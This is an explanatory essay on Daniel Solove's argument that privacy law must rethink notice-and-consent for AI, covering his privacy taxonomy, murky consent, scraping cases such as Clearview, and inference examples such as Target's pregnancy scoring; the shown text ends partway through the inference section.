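# Daniel Solove's argument that privacy law must rethink itself for AI

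## What Solove means by privacy, and what he says AI changes

Daniel J. Solove is an American law professor who has worked on the meaning of privacy since the late 1990s. He argues that artificial intelligence mostly enlarges and recombines privacy problems that computers had already caused, and so exposes long-standing faults in privacy law. The chief fault, he says, is that the law leaves people to protect themselves by reading notices, giving or refusing consent, and exercising rights over their data. He makes the argument most fully in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025), an article in the Florida Law Review.

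Solove holds a chair in intellectual property and technology law at George Washington University. He has published more than 10 books and 100 articles, according to TeachPrivacy's *Prof. Daniel Solove on Privacy + AI*, and co-wrote a leading textbook on information privacy law. His most relevant books here are *The Digital Person* (2004), on databases; *Understanding Privacy* (2008), which sets out his theory of privacy; and *On Privacy and Technology* (2025), a short synthesis for general readers. His company, TeachPrivacy, sells privacy and security training. In *2025 Highlights*, he puts its library at more than 180 courses.

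Solove criticises the American approach, which is called notice and choice. A company posts a notice saying what it does with personal data, and may then do it unless the person opts out or leaves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act against a company that breaks its own notice. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is stricter. Consent must be express, people have rights to see, correct and erase their data, and organisations have duties of their own. Solove still finds individual control at its core, and he calls the tasks that both systems leave to individuals "privacy self-management".

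### A family of problems

Solove's theory of privacy began with an objection to how scholars defined it. They had looked for one element that all privacy matters share, such as secrecy or control over information. He found that every proposed element either excluded things that people plainly regard as private or included nearly everything. In *Against Privacy Essentialism*, Solove (2026) traces his alternative to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that games share no single feature, but each resembles some of the others, as relatives do. On this view, "privacy" is an umbrella term for a set of related problems, and the useful task is to describe each one.

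His article *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) did the describing. It follows personal information from collection to release and sorts sixteen problems into four groups:

- **Information collection:** surveillance and interrogation.
- **Information processing:** aggregation (combining scattered data, which reveal more together than apart), identification, insecurity, secondary use (using data for a new purpose without consent) and exclusion (giving people no notice of, or say in, what happens to their data).
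- **Information dissemination:** breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure of intimate matters such as nudity, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation of someone's identity, and distortion (spreading false or misleading information about someone).
- **Invasion:** intrusion on someone's solitude, and interference with personal decisions.

The list helps identify privacy problems, such as aggregation, that a judge who equates privacy with secrecy would miss. In a 1989 case, *Reporters Committee*, the US Supreme Court found a privacy interest in a compiled criminal history, although someone willing to search courthouses and police stations across the country might have found the entries one by one. The law does not have to act on every problem on the list. Surveillance, for example, also has benefits, and Solove wants policymakers to weigh them against the harm.

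Several of the processing problems can arise without anyone watching, which Solove illustrates in *The Digital Person* by comparing two novels. He thought Franz Kafka's *The Trial* fit most commercial databases better than George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which writers on databases had relied on. In Orwell's novel, Big Brother watches people in order to control them, and people conform because someone may be looking. Solove argued that the companies had no wish to suppress anyone, much of the data was mundane, and few people changed their behaviour because of it. In *The Trial*, officials arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, and a court he cannot understand proceeds from records he cannot see. K.'s trouble is that an indifferent institution is using information to decide his fate without his participation, and it has little to do with exposed secrets.

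In *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, María Angel and Ryan Calo (2024) mention a case that closely fits the Kafka metaphor. A renter lost an apartment because a screening company's automated check had pulled in the criminal records of women with different middle names, races and birth dates. This could happen without anyone spying on her, so a law against spying would not have helped.

### The argument about AI

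The 2025 article begins by describing AI systems as taking in data and producing results, with privacy problems at both ends. On the input side, companies gather training data, often by scraping (automated extraction from websites) and sometimes with questionable consent. On the output side, systems infer facts that people never disclosed, generate deceptive material, predict behaviour and feed decisions about individuals. They also make it easier to watch and identify people.

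Solove argues that most of these are old problems that AI amplifies or recombines (his word is "remix"). As an example of amplification, cameras recorded streets long before software could identify the people in the footage. Recombination causes the law more trouble, because many statutes have separate rules for collecting data and processing them. A company that infers an illness from shopping records does both at once. It processes data it already holds and obtains a fact it never asked for, so limits on collection don't cover the inference. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), on privacy harm in AI systems, supports this part of the case. It argues that the legal significance of memorised training data, extraction and inference lies in how they interact, and recommends that assessors look again at each stage.

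Solove also argues that the law was handling these problems badly before anyone marketed machine learning as AI. Critics had attacked notice and choice for decades because hardly anyone reads the notices. He concludes that legislators who add an AI statute to existing privacy law would be wrongly assuming that the law is basically sound and needs only a supplement.

That conclusion depends much more on the history than on the claim that little is new. Even if half of AI's privacy problems had no precedent, a law built on unread notices would still fail on the other half, and there is no obvious reason it would do better on the new ones.

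Solove uses the term "AI exceptionalism" for treating AI as so special that people no longer recognise familiar privacy problems in it. He worries that a general AI law, which has many subjects to cover, may leave privacy issues unaddressed. Rules that apply only to AI would also miss the same conduct when it involves simpler software. It is also hard to decide what counts as AI because, he complains, the industry uses the label for nearly any piece of code.

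Solove objects to passing an AI act and leaving the rest of privacy law as it stands, but he does not oppose AI legislation as such. In 1996 the federal judge Frank Easterbrook argued that the internet no more needed its own body of law than horses did. Solove calls him only partly right, because AI has features that do need special consideration. He offers a roadmap instead of a model law, and he takes no position on whether legislators should pass new statutes or amend old ones.

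### Does it matter whether AI is intelligent?

Solove supports his case for continuity partly by describing the technology. He writes that today's systems "are not actually intelligent". In his account, they are machine learning algorithms that recognise patterns in enormous quantities of data, descend from work of the 1940s, and have been rebranded by marketers. This description was already contestable for chatbots, and it is a poor guide to the AI agents of late 2026, which carry out long tasks, keep a memory between sessions and deal with other agents. Pattern recognition may be a defensible account of how these agents work, but a legislator can learn very little from it about what they can do.

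The legal argument does not depend on the description of AI as stupid. A patient whose records leak suffers the same harm whether a clerk, a script or an AI agent sent them. But an agent's capability does affect how much of the privacy risk is new. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) separates the risks that agents inherit from language models, such as leaking training data, from those they introduce, above all carrying information between contexts that a user would keep apart. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent's actions can reveal something about a person even when it transmits no sensitive data, and that deleting data gets much harder once an agent needs its memory to do its work.

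Solove's list includes most of the results, such as secondary use and disclosure. In the older cases, someone at a company chose to reuse or share the data, whereas an AI agent may pick the recipient halfway through a task without anyone at the company having considered that choice.

*From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) observes that AI systems that converse and seem clever tempt users to tell them too much. On a related point, Solove warns that the metaphors people use for AI affect how much they trust it.

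### Testing the claim on 321 incidents

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023), a group led from Carnegie Mellon University, used Solove's list to find out what AI changes. Their paper, *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, draws its cases from a public database of AI controversies curated by journalists. Of the database's 1,049 entries, 364 carried a privacy label. The researchers dropped those that did not involve AI or did not put users' privacy at risk, which left 310. They also checked a tenth of the unlabelled entries and found 11 more cases.

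The researchers adapted Solove's categories as they read. Two coders then independently labelled 65 of the cases to test the scheme, and their agreement averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. One incident could involve several risks. For every incident, the pair also discussed what part AI had played. They said AI "created" a risk when its capabilities or requirements fundamentally enabled it, as with deepfake pornography. They said AI "exacerbated" a risk when the root cause lay elsewhere but AI increased its scale, scope, frequency or intensity. Otherwise they recorded no meaningful change.

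| Risk | Incidents (of 321) | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 160 | Exacerbated |
| Surveillance | 150 | Exacerbated |
| Exclusion | 149 | Exacerbated |
| Identification | 124 | Created new types |
| Aggregation | 49 | Created new types |
| Disclosure | 45 | Created new types and exacerbated |
| Secondary use | 39 | Exacerbated |
| Physiognomy | 27 | Created a new category |
| Increased accessibility | 23 | Exacerbated |
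| Distortion (merged with appropriation) | 20 | Created new types |
| Exposure | 17 | Created new types |
| Insecurity | 17 | Exacerbated |

AI created or exacerbated a risk in 298 of the 321 incidents, or 92.8%. This is consistent with the argument of Solove, who says AI may take old problems to unprecedented levels. The effect was uneven, though. In 76 of the 149 exclusion cases, the problem was ordinary covert processing, which AI had not changed.

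Lee and colleagues' result supports Solove on the kinds of problem. Eleven of the twelve risks come from his 2006 list, and four of his sixteen problems (interrogation, blackmail, breach of confidentiality and decisional interference) did not appear. The exception is physiognomy, which means guessing someone's character, emotions or sexual orientation from their face or voice. Lee and colleagues separate it from aggregation because it draws unfounded conclusions from features that nobody can control, rather than using real facts about the person's conduct. The distinction is fair, although physiognomy is a pseudoscience much older than computers.

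The test was not neutral, because coders who begin with Solove's categories will tend to find that incidents fit them. The data also stop in August 2023, before agents were common. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) instead built its list of AI harms from the bottom up, using social media posts. It still places privacy violations with scams and cybersecurity among the classic technology harms, and reserves the group specific to AI for problems such as hallucinations and autonomous agents. *Privy* (2025), which presents a tool to help product teams foresee privacy risks, likewise describes AI's privacy risks as widely understood to be extensions of long-standing concerns.

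*Privacy in the Age of AI* (2025), which distilled 19 risks from 45 studies, by contrast calls the challenges unprecedented, mainly because AI can infer new personal data from old. *SkillPrivus* (2026) also added inference as its own category when it adapted Solove's taxonomy to audit the skills that extend AI agents. Solove's 2006 list has no separate entry for inference, which looks like the area it covers least. Solove concedes that he would not propose an identical taxonomy today, and would probably split some problems and add others.

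### Who should decide, and where privacy ends

Even if the problems are old, privacy lawyers may not be the right people to deal with them. In his blog post *Privacy Law Is Devouring Internet Law (and Other Doctrines)…To Everyone’s Detriment*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who specialises in the internet, objects to privacy experts making policy outside their "swimlanes". He expects them to make avoidable errors because they lack expertise, and to give privacy too much weight against everything else. He also thinks politicians use the word "privacy" as cover. His example is California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which he regards as censorship of online speech presented as protection of children's privacy.

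Solove replies that he never claimed every policy question was a privacy question, and that privacy experts are qualified to address the privacy side of those that have one. He accepts that AI also raises issues of copyright, safety and free speech, and that privacy law will only sometimes be the right tool. Goldman wants privacy expertise "at the table", so the two agree more than their tone suggests. But Solove mostly defends the experts' competence and says little about Goldman's worry over how they weigh privacy against other interests. Although he says elsewhere in the article that competing interests may defeat a privacy claim, Goldman doubts whether privacy specialists would ever conclude that they had. Solove also does not respond to the California example.

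Angel and Calo challenge the lack of a definition of privacy. If a harm counts as a privacy problem once enough courts and scholars discuss it as one, they ask whose recognition counts and how much is enough. Discrimination and algorithmic manipulation were absent from the 2006 list, but both appear in a typology of privacy harms that Solove published with Danielle Citron in 2022. What counts as privacy affects which institution should handle a problem, since the FTC may be better suited to information privacy while the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers know more about discrimination. It also affects trade-offs, because checking an AI system for bias can involve giving outsiders access to its training data, and calling both the bias and the access "privacy" problems doesn't help anyone choose between them.

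They say they are not returning to a single definition of privacy, but they propose a test. A privacy problem must involve an observation that exposes people to an unbalanced information relationship and leaves them vulnerable or powerless.

Solove still calls this essentialism, and his best reply is that "observation" is either too broad or too narrow. If it covers nearly anything one can do with data, it no longer sets a boundary, and a narrower reading leaves out disclosure, which most people would call a central case, and deepfakes, which show nothing true about anyone. His own list counts deepfakes as distortion when they deceive, and as appropriation of a person's identity even when they don't.

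Solove also argues that narrow definitions of privacy have done visible damage. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged people as potential terrorists. The Supreme Court denied standing to those whose reports had not been sent to anyone else, apparently because it saw no harm without disclosure. Solove knows of no case in which an overly broad idea of privacy reduced protection, and says his critics offer none. On trade-offs, he answers that resolving conflicts between values requires judging the values themselves, whatever they are called.

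The critics' worry seems to me too narrow for courts and legislators, but it does point to a weakness in the thesis about AI. If something counts as a privacy problem whenever it resembles an existing one, almost any harm that AI does with personal data will resemble an older problem, and the claim that little is new becomes very hard to disprove. The claim that the law was already failing is easier to check, because one can find out whether people read the notices and whether their consent limits anything.

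## Why he thinks consent and individual rights fail

Solove's argument that privacy law was already failing predates the current wave of AI. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argued that under the law, people must weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each use of their data, and their consent then permits nearly anything. He thought people could not make this judgment, partly because of how they think and partly because of how the data economy works.

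People tend to give too little weight to vague, distant harms, a limit on thinking that is familiar from psychology. Suppose a shop offers a customer 10% off if she lets it track what she looks at on its website. She gets the discount today, but any harm depends on what she looks at next year and what an algorithm infers from it.

Structural limits would prevent even a perfectly rational customer from managing their own privacy. Solove's summary of the article lists three. Too many organisations hold data for anyone to deal with each separately, many harms come from data that different organisations combine over time, and nobody can weigh the harms and benefits of a disclosure without knowing what will happen to the data later. For example, a woman might sensibly tell a pharmacy, a fitness app and a supermarket one dull fact each, and a company that buys all three could work out that she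 is pregnant. Better notices might help with the psychological problems, but no notice from the pharmacy could have warned her about that buyer.

Solove argued that people's consent to the use of their data is usually meaningless, but that letting the law decide for them would take away their choice even more directly. He called this the consent dilemma and proposed a way out a decade later.

### The arithmetic of reading

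Solove's best-known figure, cited in *Murky Consent* (2024), comes from a 2008 study by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor. They found that privacy notices averaged 2,514 words, and estimated that reading the notices a person encounters would take about 201 hours a year. At 250 words a minute, one notice takes about ten minutes, so 201 hours is roughly 1,200 notices a year, or more than three a day.

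In 2018, the privacy notices of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words, 58% more than in the earlier study. If the number of notices had stayed the same, total reading time would be about 317 hours, or nearly eight 40-hour weeks. This is a rough estimate, because twenty popular apps are not a fair sample of everything people use.

Hardly anyone reads licence agreements or opts out of data sharing. Solove cites research in which one or two of every 1,000 software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and another study in which making people click "I agree" raised readership by only 1%. In one survey, 0.5% of bank customers had used their right to opt out of data sharing.

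Solove's case would hold even if people had time to read every privacy notice. Cutting each one to a tenth of its 2008 length would reduce the reading from 201 hours a year to about 20, which a determined person could manage. But Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton found in an experiment that simplifying notices had essentially no effect on what people understood or were willing to disclose. A short notice also leaves out most of what matters, such as how well a company's suppliers protect the data. Even Solove says he cannot confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. To judge one company properly, he would have to question its engineers and read its contracts.

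The GDPR at least does not treat silence as agreement, but its requirement of express consent makes the scale problem worse, because an organisation that relies on consent must get it separately for each purpose. People faced with so many requests click to make them go away. European regulators acknowledge this "click fatigue" but leave companies to solve it.

### From consent to rights

*The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023) extends the argument to the rights people can use after a company has their data, such as the eight in the GDPR. Solove thinks these rights help in a few isolated cases but are hopeless as the main protection, because a person would have to use several of them against hundreds or thousands of organisations, then start again as the data change. Credit agencies, for example, constantly add information to their reports, so someone who wanted an accurate report might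 have to check it every day.

Even a successful request may not fix the underlying problem. A person can get a wrong entry in a credit report corrected, but cannot use that right to challenge the method that turns the entries into a score. If the method unfairly penalises people who move house often, an accurate record of their moves won't help them. Solove wants the law to put more of the work on organisations, for example by requiring them to keep accurate records whether or not anyone complains.

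He also thinks that rights shift blame onto individuals. California's privacy regulator once ran a newspaper advertisement telling residents that "the ball is in your court". In a reply reproduced on the website PogoWasRight, Solove admired the effort to educate people but objected that it gave them a job they were ill-equipped to do, and that others would then blame them for failing.

### What AI adds

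People can consent only to uses that somebody can describe at the time. A company may want to use years of customer data to train a model that nobody had imagined when it collected the data. In the United States, it can often get permission by editing its privacy notice. Thomas Haley, whose research Solove cites, examined the terms of 122 leading websites and found that every site reserved the right to change its terms unilaterally.

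In March 2023, Zoom rewrote its terms in a way that appeared to let it train AI on customers' content. The change attracted little attention until August, when a website pointed out the clause and customers protested. Zoom revised the terms twice within days, finally promising not to train AI models on customers' audio, video or chats. As Solove would predict, most customers had missed the change, but one person who read the terms and had an audience was enough to get it reversed.

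Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asked its users more openly. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on new and resumed chats from its consumer plans unless users opted out, and gave them some weeks to decide. The switch allowing training was already on in the pop-up. For users who left it on, Anthropic extended storage from 30 days to five years. They could opt out later, but that would not change models already trained on their chats. A user could hardly have known what those models would be able to do, and if she had discussed a friend's illness with the chatbot, the friend had no say.

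A model's output about one person also depends on data about millions of others. Suppose a lender trains a model on past borrowers and finds that people who shop late at night repay less often. An applicant who kept her own records out of the training data would still be scored on that pattern. In *Kafka in the Age of AI* (2024), Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, conclude that control over one's own data is the wrong tool for such decisions. Their point is strong for predictions but weaker for a chatbot that leaks what a user typed, because control over that data could have protected the user.

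### Murky consent

Solove proposes to resolve the dilemma by treating consent as a matter of degree. He argues that most privacy consent falls somewhere between a real agreement and none, and that the law should call it murky and let it authorise only limited uses of data.

Solove keeps consent because some people want to trade data for a discount or let an app follow their location. A law that overrode every ill-informed choice would have to manage nearly every use of personal data, and he thinks respecting autonomy includes letting people make foolish decisions. He is equally wary of making consent more rigorous. Someone who clicks "accept" on a cookie banner usually just wants it gone, but the company then has a documented agreement and may feel entitled to do more with the data. This is plausible, although he offers no evidence that companies with opt-in consent behave more boldly.

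Four duties would limit what a company could do with murky consent:

- It would have to ask in a way that suits the risk. A posted notice might do for low-risk uses, but riskier ones would need an opt-in, and the riskiest would need warnings or something to slow people down. Trickery would make the consent invalid.
- It could not defeat people's reasonable expectations about their data.
- It would owe people loyalty, which means putting their interests before its own. Solove thinks this would rule out many clauses that make customers give up the right to sue.
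- It could not expose individuals or society to unreasonable risk. A high risk might be reasonable if the benefit were large, and a small one unreasonable if there were no benefit.

Zoom's clause would probably have failed the test of expectations, since few people join a video call expecting to train an AI system. Solove says a line in a privacy notice should not be enough to permit uses such as AI training. The Anthropic case is harder, because by 2025 many chatbot users may have expected their conversations to become training data. Solove bases the test on social norms, but norms follow practice, so a use can become reasonable to expect once enough companies adopt it. Most of the protection would then have to come from the duties of loyalty and reasonable risk.

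Consent would decide rather little under this scheme. It could not justify a use that breached any of the four duties, and a sensible law might allow a use that satisfied all four without asking anyone. People would mainly keep the power to refuse, or later withdraw from, uses the law considers acceptable. That power is worth having, but it is closer to a veto than to what most people mean by consent.

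Solove wants companies to be unsure whether the consent they obtain will hold up, because he thinks the uncertainty will make them careful. He would leave regulators and courts to work out the details case by case. Large companies can afford the lawyers needed to deal with that uncertainty much more easily than small ones can. He also admits that the duties he proposes will achieve little without rigorous enforcement.

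### People who hand control back

Solove argued in earlier work that people could not manage their own privacy. In the essay with Hartzog, he adds that many would not do it even if they could. He had once used Kafka to describe powerlessness, but he and Hartzog emphasise how readily Kafka's characters obey. In the parable *Before the Law*, a man waits for years outside an open gate because a doorkeeper has advised him not to enter, and he dies there although nobody ever stopped him. Solove and Hartzog think people treat their data in much the same way. They argue that if the law gave people property rights in their data, companies would persuade them to trade those rights "for trinkets".

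The essay cites psychological research as well as novels, which cannot establish how people behave. Laura Brandimarte and colleagues found in 2012 that technology meant to give people more control over their information led them to reveal more of it. Yafit Lev-Aretz and Aileen Nielsen found that people often blamed themselves when someone used their data in ways they had not expected or wanted.

Giving up data is not always submission, however, as Hartzog says in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI*. People may need to apply for a job or want to borrow a library book, and refusing every digital service that collects their data is unrealistic. Hartzog and Solove debated whether the system or human nature was to blame, and settled on a bit of both. The balance matters a great deal for the remedy, because a law requiring better alternatives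 could make people's choices meaningful if they give in for lack of good options, but not if they have a deep urge to comply. The essay's evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

Solove and Hartzog want to replace the individual control model with a societal structure model, in which the law limits what organisations may do with data regardless of what individuals choose. They see this model in the EU's AI Act, which prohibits some uses of AI and restricts others according to risk. The GDPR is partly structural too, since it makes organisations justify their processing, collect no more data than they need and assess risks. But Solove and Hartzog find these provisions too vague and say companies can satisfy some of them with perfunctory paperwork.

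Hendrix asks who would decide what is good for society. Hartzog grants that scepticism about policymakers is one of the better features of the control model. He would base the rules on widely shared values, such as honesty and equality, and on existing law against the abuse of unequal relationships. These values are too broad to settle the hard cases. For example, Hartzog wants to ban facial recognition outright, and many people who care about honesty and equality would disagree.

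### Contract law and software agents

A privacy notice looks like a set of promises, but American courts have not settled whether customers can enforce it as a contract. One court held in 2004 that an airline's broad statements of policy did not generally support a contract claim, while another held in 2021 that the privacy notice for Google's Chrome browser was part of the company's contract with its users.

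In *Privacy as Contract?* (January 2026), Hartzog and Solove reject this remedy. They argue that contract law gives too little weight to differences in power, focuses on individuals at the expense of groups, and accepts the same false consent as privacy law. They expect its wider use to weaken privacy protection. Solove had given part of the reason in *Murky Consent*, where he argued that companies write the terms and that the more formal an agreement looks, the more authority it lends them.

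Legal scholars Robin Kar and Xiaowei Yu reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2025. They call most online terms "pseudo-contract" and want courts to enforce only those that a company communicates cooperatively enough to produce a shared meaning. A customer's failure to understand the terms would then be a reason under contract law itself to disregard them. Hartzog and Solove reply to reformers generally that contract law is too deeply rooted in individual control. Courts also seem unlikely to adopt so large a change, since they rarely strike down consumer terms as unconscionable.

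Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, consider what would happen if Kar and Yu's proposal were adopted. They expect companies would rewrite their terms in a few plain paragraphs, but people still wouldn't read them. A software agent could read the terms instead and reject any that conflicted with the preferences its user had explained in a short interview.

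A current language model can read the 1,200 notices, about three million words, quickly and cheaply, which challenges Solove's premise about scale. Solove doubts that software can make privacy choices well, because they depend on context, and he points to failures such as Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to track the user. But Do Not Track sent every website the same message, and neither the US nor the EU enforced it. An agent that can ask its user about context should do better, provided that companies have to respect its choices.

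Solove's other premises still hold. An agent can read only what a company discloses, and it cannot foresee what a buyer will do with the data three years later. Users who refuse can also lose the service, so Pasquale and Carter suggest barring companies from cutting off existing customers who reject new terms.

Pasquale and Carter worry that technology companies might fill the app stores with agents that quietly favour the companies' interests, so they consider licensing agents or making them legally loyal to their users. People might also instruct honest agents to sell their data for too little. If a bank offers a small one-off discount for tracking what customers do in other apps, each customer may reasonably accept, and the bank ends up with an enormously valuable picture of all of them. As a starting point for discussion, Pasquale and Carter propose that companies pay people 66% of the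 value of their data. They call agents a "second-best" response, and think strong regulation may well be better but is very unlikely at the federal level in the United States. Relying on agents would still require much of the regulation that Solove wants.

### What rights can still do

California has made the right to deletion easier to use without such an agent. Under a 2023 state law, a resident can tell every registered data broker to delete her data with a single request on a government website. (Data brokers sell information about people they have no direct dealings with.) The site opened in January 2026, and since August brokers have had to check it for requests at least every 45 days. Because one request replaces hundreds and stays in effect, Solove's objection about scale loses most of its force for deletion requests to data brokers. The resident still has to know about the site and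 use it, and the request does not cover data she gave directly to a shop or a chatbot company. Solove could fairly claim the system as support, since it imposes a recurring duty on the brokers.

Margot Kaminski, a law professor who studies how to regulate algorithms, defended individual rights in *The Case for Data Privacy Rights* (2022). She considers them necessary but not sufficient for data protection. Solove also calls rights an important component, so their disagreement is in large part about emphasis. Solove and Hartzog quote her observation that the GDPR tries to provide "backstops beyond individual control", but find them too weak.

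Her argument bears on the premise that rights fail unless people can use them systematically. Solove himself notes that regulators learn of many violations through individual complaints, and that breaches that don't involve rights are much harder to discover. A right that one person in a thousand uses may therefore protect the other 999, if that person's complaint leads to an investigation. The Zoom episode supports Daniel Susser's similar argument, in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (2019), that the law should keep notices as a source of transparency even if it stops treating them as a basis for consent.

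Solove's argument assumes that present privacy laws do not work. In *Privacy Law's Reality Check* (2026), Ella Corren brings together empirical studies from law, computer science and economics to assess these laws by two standards, subjective and objective privacy. She concludes that they fall short on both, mainly because their goals and methods do not fit the structure of the data economy. Her conclusion agrees with Solove's diagnosis, and her call for stronger objective protections is close to his remedy.

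This evidence is weaker support for replacing individual control with structural rules. Privacy laws such as the GDPR often combine the two, so their poor results could count against either. Corren also faults researchers for focusing on procedural compliance and visible behaviour while neglecting what companies do with data out of public view. Structural rules would have to change those less visible practices to be effective.

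## Scraped data, inferences and predictions about people

Consent and individual rights are of some use when a person knows who holds her data and what it contains. But she may not know who has scraped her data or what others have inferred about her. Predictions add another difficulty because they concern things she has not done yet.

### Scraping

Programs have scraped, or copied, data from websites since the early 1990s, when search engines began to index the web. A site's owner can ask scrapers to stay away through a text file called robots.txt, but the file has no legal force. Scraping has become far more common because AI developers need training data. Solove and Hartzog (2025) argue in *The Great Scrape* that scraping personal data breaks nearly every principle behind modern privacy laws. They list eight: fairness, individual control, transparency, consent, keeping to a stated purpose,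 collecting no more than that purpose requires, controlling transfers to others, and security.

Clearview AI copied more than three billion photographs from social media and other sites to build a facial recognition tool, which it mostly licenses to police. It did not tell the people in the pictures or ask their permission. Police could now use a wedding photo that someone had posted for her friends to identify her. If she deleted the photo, Clearview would still have its copy, and she could hardly ask a company she had never heard of to delete it. Many laws would have required her social network to vet a business partner and sign a contract before sharing the photo, but Clearview took it without being vetted or signing a contract.

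Data protection authorities in France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million under the GDPR. In the United States, the company was vulnerable mainly because Illinois requires written permission before a business collects biometric data. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under that law and reached a settlement that stops Clearview from giving most private businesses access to its database. The settlement also gave Illinois residents a way to opt out, although the law requires businesses to have people opt in before collecting their faceprints.

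Most American privacy law offers less protection against scraping. Many state consumer privacy laws exempt "publicly available" information, which they define in different ways. A person suing for disclosure of private facts must show that the defendant spread them widely, but a scraper may not share them at all. A claim for intrusion will probably fail because the data were already public.

### Does posting something make it public?

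Clearview and OpenAI have defended their scraping by saying that the data were publicly available. Solove and Hartzog reply that "public" can mean widely known, officially open to all, or simply "not private", and that the last meaning assumes what the scraper needs to prove. Other customers in a pharmacy may glimpse what a woman takes off the shelf, but almost nobody else can find out. People rely on this obscurity, and a scraper removes it by making scattered details easy to collect and search.

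They cite *Reporters Committee*, the 1989 decision on compiled criminal histories, and *Carpenter* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain extended records of a phone's location. The Court went further on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a credit union robbery had used a "geofence" warrant, a request to a company for data on phones near a crime scene. *Carpenter* covered days or months of records, while *Chatrie* concerned only a few hours, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The Court held, six to three, that phone users keep a reasonable expectation of privacy even if they have opted into Google's location history, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable.

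*Chatrie* supports Solove's argument about consent, since the Court refused to treat an opt-in as surrendering the data to the police. It gives less support to his argument about scraping, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and a company's location records were never on the open web. A judge could accept both location cases and still let a business copy public LinkedIn profiles. *Reporters Committee* is closer to scraping, because the separate entries were open to anyone, but the Court was interpreting a privacy exemption in freedom of information law. These decisions show that exposure does not always end a privacy interest, but they do not establish that scraping violates that interest.

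### When scraping would be allowed

Solove and Hartzog would treat the mass scraping of personal data as a privilege, available only when it serves the public interest. They do not want to ban scraping, since search engines depend on it, as do journalists and researchers who investigate technology companies. The risk of harm would have to be reasonable, and the benefits to society would have to outweigh that risk and at least equal the scraper's own gain. Decisions about permitted uses would need a fair and open process, and the ordinary protections of privacy law would still apply to scraped data wherever possible. Legislators could add firm rules, such as a ban on scraping for biometric purposes or exemptions for academics and journalists.

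The websites would have duties too. Solove and Hartzog think a site that lets anyone harvest its users' data has failed to keep the data secure, and that some scraping should count as a data breach. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued that scraping is automated browsing and collects only what a human visitor could record by hand. But nobody could have built Clearview's database by hand, and Solove and Hartzog reasonably treat scraping on that scale as a different kind of activity.

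A duty to block scrapers could also give platforms a respectable excuse to shut out people investigating them. Solove and Hartzog know that companies use privacy as a pretext for acting against competitors. They would therefore let sites exploit their own data in harmless ways if the sites also opened that data for work in the public interest.

The competition problem came up in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses based on them, until LinkedIn told it to stop. In a preliminary ruling, a federal appeals court thought copying publicly accessible data probably did not violate the main federal hacking law. It briefly considered the privacy of LinkedIn's half a billion members but gave more weight to hiQ's interest in staying in business. Solove thinks the court was wrong to let competition override privacy, but he shares its concern that large companies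 will dominate AI if firms can use only the data they already hold.

A German case shows how large that advantage can be. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by its adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court took the preliminary view that Meta had a "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using data, and gave weight to users' chance to object. Solove and Hartzog had called that ground "far from reliable" for AI training, partly because scraped data nearly always include or imply something sensitive. The court did not think sensitive details in the posts ruled out the training. However, Meta was using posts from its own platforms and could offer its users a way to object, while a start-up that scraped the same posts would have had no such relationship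 with those users.

Free speech may be the harder obstacle in the United States. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped companies from using pharmacy records of doctors' prescriptions in marketing but let others use them for research. The majority objected that the law discriminated by content and speaker. A rule that let journalists and researchers scrape data but not marketers would invite the same objection, which *The Great Scrape* does not answer. In his article on AI, Solove relies on a 1999 decision that let California release arrestees' addresses only to people who promised not to use them to sell things. That decision helps with records the government controls, but most scraped data come from private websites.

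The public interest test is also hard to apply to a general chatbot. Solove and Hartzog allow scraping for profit but say workplace efficiency and convenience are not enough to justify it. The same model may help a scientist look for a drug and an office worker write emails faster, and its developer has to collect the data before anyone knows how people will use it. The test would easily rule out Clearview's scraping, but it gives a regulator much less help with the companies that scrape the most.

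### Inference

A company can also learn private facts about people from data that aren't private. Solove attributes this to the aggregation effect, his term for what scattered data reveal when combined. A machine learning system compares a person's record with those of many others and infers that she shares other characteristics with the people whose records resemble hers.

Target, an American retailer, used this method to find pregnant customers. The journalist Charles Duhigg reported in 2012 that the company's analysts studied what women on its baby registry had bought and found about 25 products that together let them score how likely a customer was to be pregnant. Many of the women had bought unscented lotion, vitamin supplements or cotton balls, for example. Target could then send advertisements for baby goods to customers with high scores. Solove repeats Duhigg's story of a father who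 complained that Target was sending such advertisements to his teenage daughter, and then discovered that she was pregnant.

The story is weak evidence of the algorithm's accuracy. Duhigg attributed it to an unnamed employee, and it does not show how many women with high scores were not pregnant. The statistician Kaiser Fung suspected there were many. Duhigg reported that Target mixed unrelated offers in with the baby coupons to avoid unsettling pregnant customers, but Fung thought the mixture also suited Target because it knew its predictions would often be wrong.

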